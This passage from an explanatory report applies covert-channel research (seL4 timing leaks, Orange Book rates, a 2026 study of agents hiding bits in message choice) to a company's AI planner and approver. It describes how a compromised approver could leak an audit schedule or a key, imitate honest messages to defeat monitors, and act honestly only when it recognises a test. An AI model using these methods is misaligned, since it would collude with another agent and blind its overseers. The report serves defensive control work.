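| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
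| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, branch target buffer | 7.5 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

In the bottom row, the measured leak is eight times as large with protection, but the increase may be noise, because a channel with no leak could have given a figure as high as 73.5.

The leak in the second row is real. Ge and colleagues attribute it to the prefetcher, a part of the processor that predicts which data a program will need next. The kernel can't reset the prefetcher, but switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, slightly above that test's threshold of 4.1. If each of the approver's 500 daily answers leaked 50 millibits, the total would be 25 bits a day.

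These results also depend on how people use the system. To stop one program from deliberately signalling to another, Ge and colleagues allow only one domain to run at a time, because programs that run together can signal through their shared connection to memory. They consider this impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where customers' programs can communicate with the outside world anyway. The company's planner and approver both run in a cloud, so the company would have to block their outside connections before a measurement of the gateway would be of much use.

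### When the sender is a language model

In the seL4 experiments, the testers could try every setting of the sender. Testers can't do that with an approver, because its answer depends on the proposal as well as the secret, and the structured form alone allows 168 million proposals, each with its own channel matrix.

The company can start by replaying a normal day's 500 proposals with each of the eight audits planted in the schedule in turn, which takes 4,000 runs. If it can also keep the model's random numbers the same, any verdict that changes must have depended on the schedule. The company can then examine the proposals whose verdicts changed and decide whether the approver needed the schedule to judge them.

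An ordinary day may not include the questions a determined planner would ask, so the company could give a second model the planner's role and tell it to identify the next audit in as few proposals as possible. If the model names the right audit after three proposals in 60% of trials, instead of the 12.5% expected from guessing, the company has directly measured the danger.

Neither test is reliable if the approver can recognise it. A compromised approver could answer honestly whenever a key looked fake or the same proposal arrived eight times, and leak only in normal use. The company can make the tests harder to recognise by planting realistic secrets, mixing test proposals with real ones and starting a fresh copy of the approver for each run.

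Testing can also miss rare leaks. If the approver leaks on one proposal in 10,000, a test on a day's 500 proposals has a 95% chance of missing the leak. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 30,000 proposals, or 60 days' worth. If the approver leaks only after a phrase known to the planner, no realistic number of ordinary proposals will reveal it. For their hardware experiments, Cock and colleagues estimated that if one setting of the sender behaved differently one time in a million, only one in 100 experiments would show it.

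### Watching the messages between agents

The company could also monitor the approver's normal output for signs of a leak. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a monitor can detect. The sender, a small Qwen model, read a technical incident report and wrote a short message telling a receiver which of 16 routes the incident should take. The report also contained a private bit that the receiver did not need to know.

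To leak the bit, the sender wrote up to 16 honest drafts. Software computed a digest of each and sent the first draft whose digest ended in the private bit. The receiver computed the same digest and recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was only slightly lower, at 98.6% of incidents compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

Pandey and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it would rate a leaking message as more suspicious than an honest one, so that 0.5 means guessing:

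| Monitor | Leaking sender | Sender that also imitates honest messages |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the style of one message | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Knows the trick, sees one message | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Knows the trick, sees 16 messages | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Also knows the private bit and the code, sees 16 messages | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second sender adjusted its choices so that its messages were about as varied as honest ones. The receiver still recovered the bit 97.7% of the time, and only a monitor that knew the private bit could reliably detect the leak.

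Pandey and colleagues also proved that this is a general limit. Suppose every message ends in a 0 or a 1, equally often. In one system the last digit is random, and in another it is the secret. The messages have the same statistics in both systems, so a monitor can't tell the systems apart, however many messages it sees, unless it also has the secret for each message.

Because the company owns the approver's files, it can match every verdict with the audit that was next at the time. But the next audit may change only once a month, so normal records allow few comparisons and the company still needs replays with planted schedules. If the planner and approver share a secret key that scrambles each bit, even matched records may show no sign of a leak.

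Restricting the messages worked better than monitoring them. Pandey and colleagues added software that replaced each message with one of 17 fixed texts, one for each route and one for a rejection. The receiver made the same decisions. The correct route was independent of the private bit, so the sender could now leak only by giving a wrong route. It gave a wrong route 1.4% of the time, which limits the leak to 0.028 bits per message, even if the two sides share a key.

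The same reasoning applies to the company's key, but it gives only weak protection. The correct verdict on a clear case never depends on the key, so only wrong verdicts on those cases can leak it. If the approver gets 1% of its 450 daily clear cases wrong, the errors could carry up to 36 bits a day, as much as a well-hidden signal in the borderline cases. The reasoning doesn't apply to the audit schedule, because some correct verdicts depend on the schedule.

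### What the Orange Book required

Governments have tried to turn this kind of analysis into a certificate. The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. It graded computer systems from D, the lowest division, to A, the highest. Gligor explains what the top three classes required for covert channels:

| Class | Channels the developer had to look for | Added requirement |
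|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | Estimate each channel's maximum rate, make its use possible to record, and test the countermeasures |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | Document the timing channels too |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels | Use formal methods in the analysis |

The measurement rules were deliberately pessimistic. Developers had to assume there was no noise, nothing else was running, and the sender and receiver needed no time to synchronise. They also had to choose the fastest operations available and describe the computer precisely enough for someone else to repeat the measurement.

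Gligor analyzes a channel in Secure Xenix in which the sender signals each bit by filling a table of files or leaving room in it. On average, setting the table takes 3.05 milliseconds and reading it takes 12.1. Switching to the receiving program and back takes another 6. Each bit takes about 21 milliseconds in total, so the channel carries about 47 bits a second. Another channel in the same system, which signals with a full or empty directory, carries only about half a bit a second.

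The Orange Book also suggested how to handle channels of different speeds. Millen recalls that it treated 100 bits a second as high because many computer terminals ran at that rate. It considered rates under 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. According to Gligor, it also advised developers to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits a second where they could, slow the others to 1 bit a second or less, and provide a way to record the use of any that remained above 0.1. They could ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits a second.

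Millen stresses that these rates were only guidelines and kept changing. He also points out that a computer's most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at 1 bit a second.

Gligor found no specific policy that justified the limits, and argued that they should depend on the secret. A system might process 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. Even a channel of 10,000 bits a second would leak only 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and people would have time to notice. But a 64-bit key that lasts for an 8-hour session would leak in 11 minutes at 0.1 bits a second. Protecting it for the whole session would require a limit of about 0.002 bits a second.

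The company's system shows the same weakness even more clearly. Its 500 verdicts a day average 0.006 bits a second, or 0.064 with the timing channel fully open, and both rates are far below the one that developers could ignore. An evaluator who followed the guidance could therefore dismiss a link that leaks the key in 35 minutes and the next audit in a single answer. The limit would have to be about 4 bits a day to protect a 128-bit key that the company replaces every 30 days.

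The guidance had two other gaps that matter for approvals. It applied to each channel separately, so a system with 20 channels of 0.09 bits a second could pass, although Gligor recommended considering channels together. It also required that a system be able to record the use of covert channels, but not that anyone turn the recording on. Even complete records might not help much, because a sender can encrypt a message before leaking it.

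### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation's secure kernel for VAX computers shows how hard it was to meet the guidelines. Gligor considered the kernel's countermeasure, fuzzy time, practical because it used little of the processor's capacity.

With fuzzy time in place, Hu's figure for the leak was less than 10 bits a second and Trostle's was about 50. Both are well below the 100 bits a second that the Orange Book treated as high, but the guidance preferred 1. The gap between the two figures is a reason to be cautious about tests in which the designers of a defence also choose the attack. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 and never sold it.

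The Common Criteria, an international standard, later replaced the Orange Book, but concern about covert channels continued. Cock and colleagues note that certified separation kernels, which divide one computer into isolated compartments, still have to limit how fast information leaks through their timing channels.

### What the seL4 proof leaves out

seL4 has something the Orange Book's authors could only hope for: a machine-checked proof, covering the code that actually runs, that the kernel enforces confidentiality. Ge and colleagues explain that it rules out storage channels through any part of the machine's state that the kernel touches. This includes internal counters like the disk quota, which an earlier generation of proofs had missed.

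The proof still doesn't cover parts of the machine that the kernel has no representation of. *Stop the Leaks!* (Heiser, 2018) lists three more gaps that the team was still working on: how the system starts up, the processor's privileged state and caches, and computers with several processor cores. The start-up gap is important because the first program to run divides memory among the domains, and the proof guarantees that the kernel will keep to that division but not that the division is the right one.

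The largest exception is timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 proofs don't model time, so they can't cover timing channels. A program could satisfy every theorem and still leak 2,400 bits a second through the cache.

Researchers have been trying to close this gap. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes time protection mathematically, in a way that connects it to the existing proofs. But it adds that current processors lack the mechanisms to remove these channels completely, so a proof has to assume better hardware than is currently available. The work was still under way in June 2026, when Sison's talk *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (2026) covered obstacles to the verification.

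This example is useful to the company mainly because what researchers proved secure was small. Nobody can prove how a large language model will behave, but a gateway that accepts a verdict, waits 10 seconds and sends one of two words could be small enough to verify. The company should make its guarantees depend on the gateway rather than on the approver wherever possible.

### What the company can certify

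A certificate that called the approver "secure" would mean little. It is more useful to list separate claims, each with its evidence, its main assumption and the changes that would make it out of date:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Test again after a change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner gets at most 500 one-bit answers a day | Verified gateway code and a full list of paths | The list is complete | The gateway, or anything the two subsystems share |
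| Timing adds nothing the planner can read | Trials with a sender written to leak | The planner's clock is no better than the testers' | The gateway, hardware or cloud service |
| The answers can't reveal the key | The approver can't access the key | Nobody has copied the key into another file | Permissions or files |
| The answers rarely depend on the audit schedule | Replays with planted schedules | The approver behaves in use as it does in tests | The model, its instructions or its files |

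The first three claims hold even if the approver is compromised, as long as their assumptions are true. The fourth depends on the approver's good behaviour, so the company shouldn't use it to justify removing any other protection.

The last column saves work by showing which tests the company has to repeat after a change. If it installs a new version of the approver, it has to repeat the replays but not the timing trials, which don't involve the approver. If it moves to different computers, it has to repeat the timing trials. Seven years of processor development made one of Cock and colleagues' nearly perfect defences nearly useless, and language models change much faster than processors. If the company rents its approver, it should choose a provider that lets it stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

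Each claim should also specify a secret and a period. A leak of "at most 0.006 bits a second" sounds reassuring, but a manager can see what is at stake more easily if told that this rate is enough to reveal the next audit within nine minutes.

### Budgeting for slower work

Designers of a secure system must also decide how much speed to give up. In Ge and colleagues' tests, time protection slowed the system fairly little. Dividing the cache slowed most programs by less than 2%, although passing a message between two programs took about 14% longer on the Arm processor. Switching between domains took about 30 microseconds on both processors, up from less than 2, but switches are rare enough that this hardly matters.

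A fixed release time can greatly reduce a server's capacity even when it adds little processor load. In Cock and colleagues' network experiment, it added only 1.7% to the processor's load, but the server began losing messages at 1,400 a second instead of 3,000 because it did nothing while it waited. Running a second copy of the server during the idle time restored most of the lost capacity but reopened the leak, because the amount of work the second copy completed depended on how long the first had been busy.

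The company could make the same mistake. An approver that finishes in two seconds will be idle for the next eight, and someone will eventually suggest using that time for other proposals. If the planner can see how quickly those other proposals get through, it can again tell how long the approver spent on the planner's proposal. At 500 proposals a day, the company doesn't need to use the idle time.

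Testing also needs a computing budget. Replaying one day's proposals with eight schedules uses as much computing as eight days of normal work, and searching for a leak that occurs once in 10,000 proposals would use 480 days' worth. The company could run the short replay after every change to the approver and the long search only when it introduces a new model.
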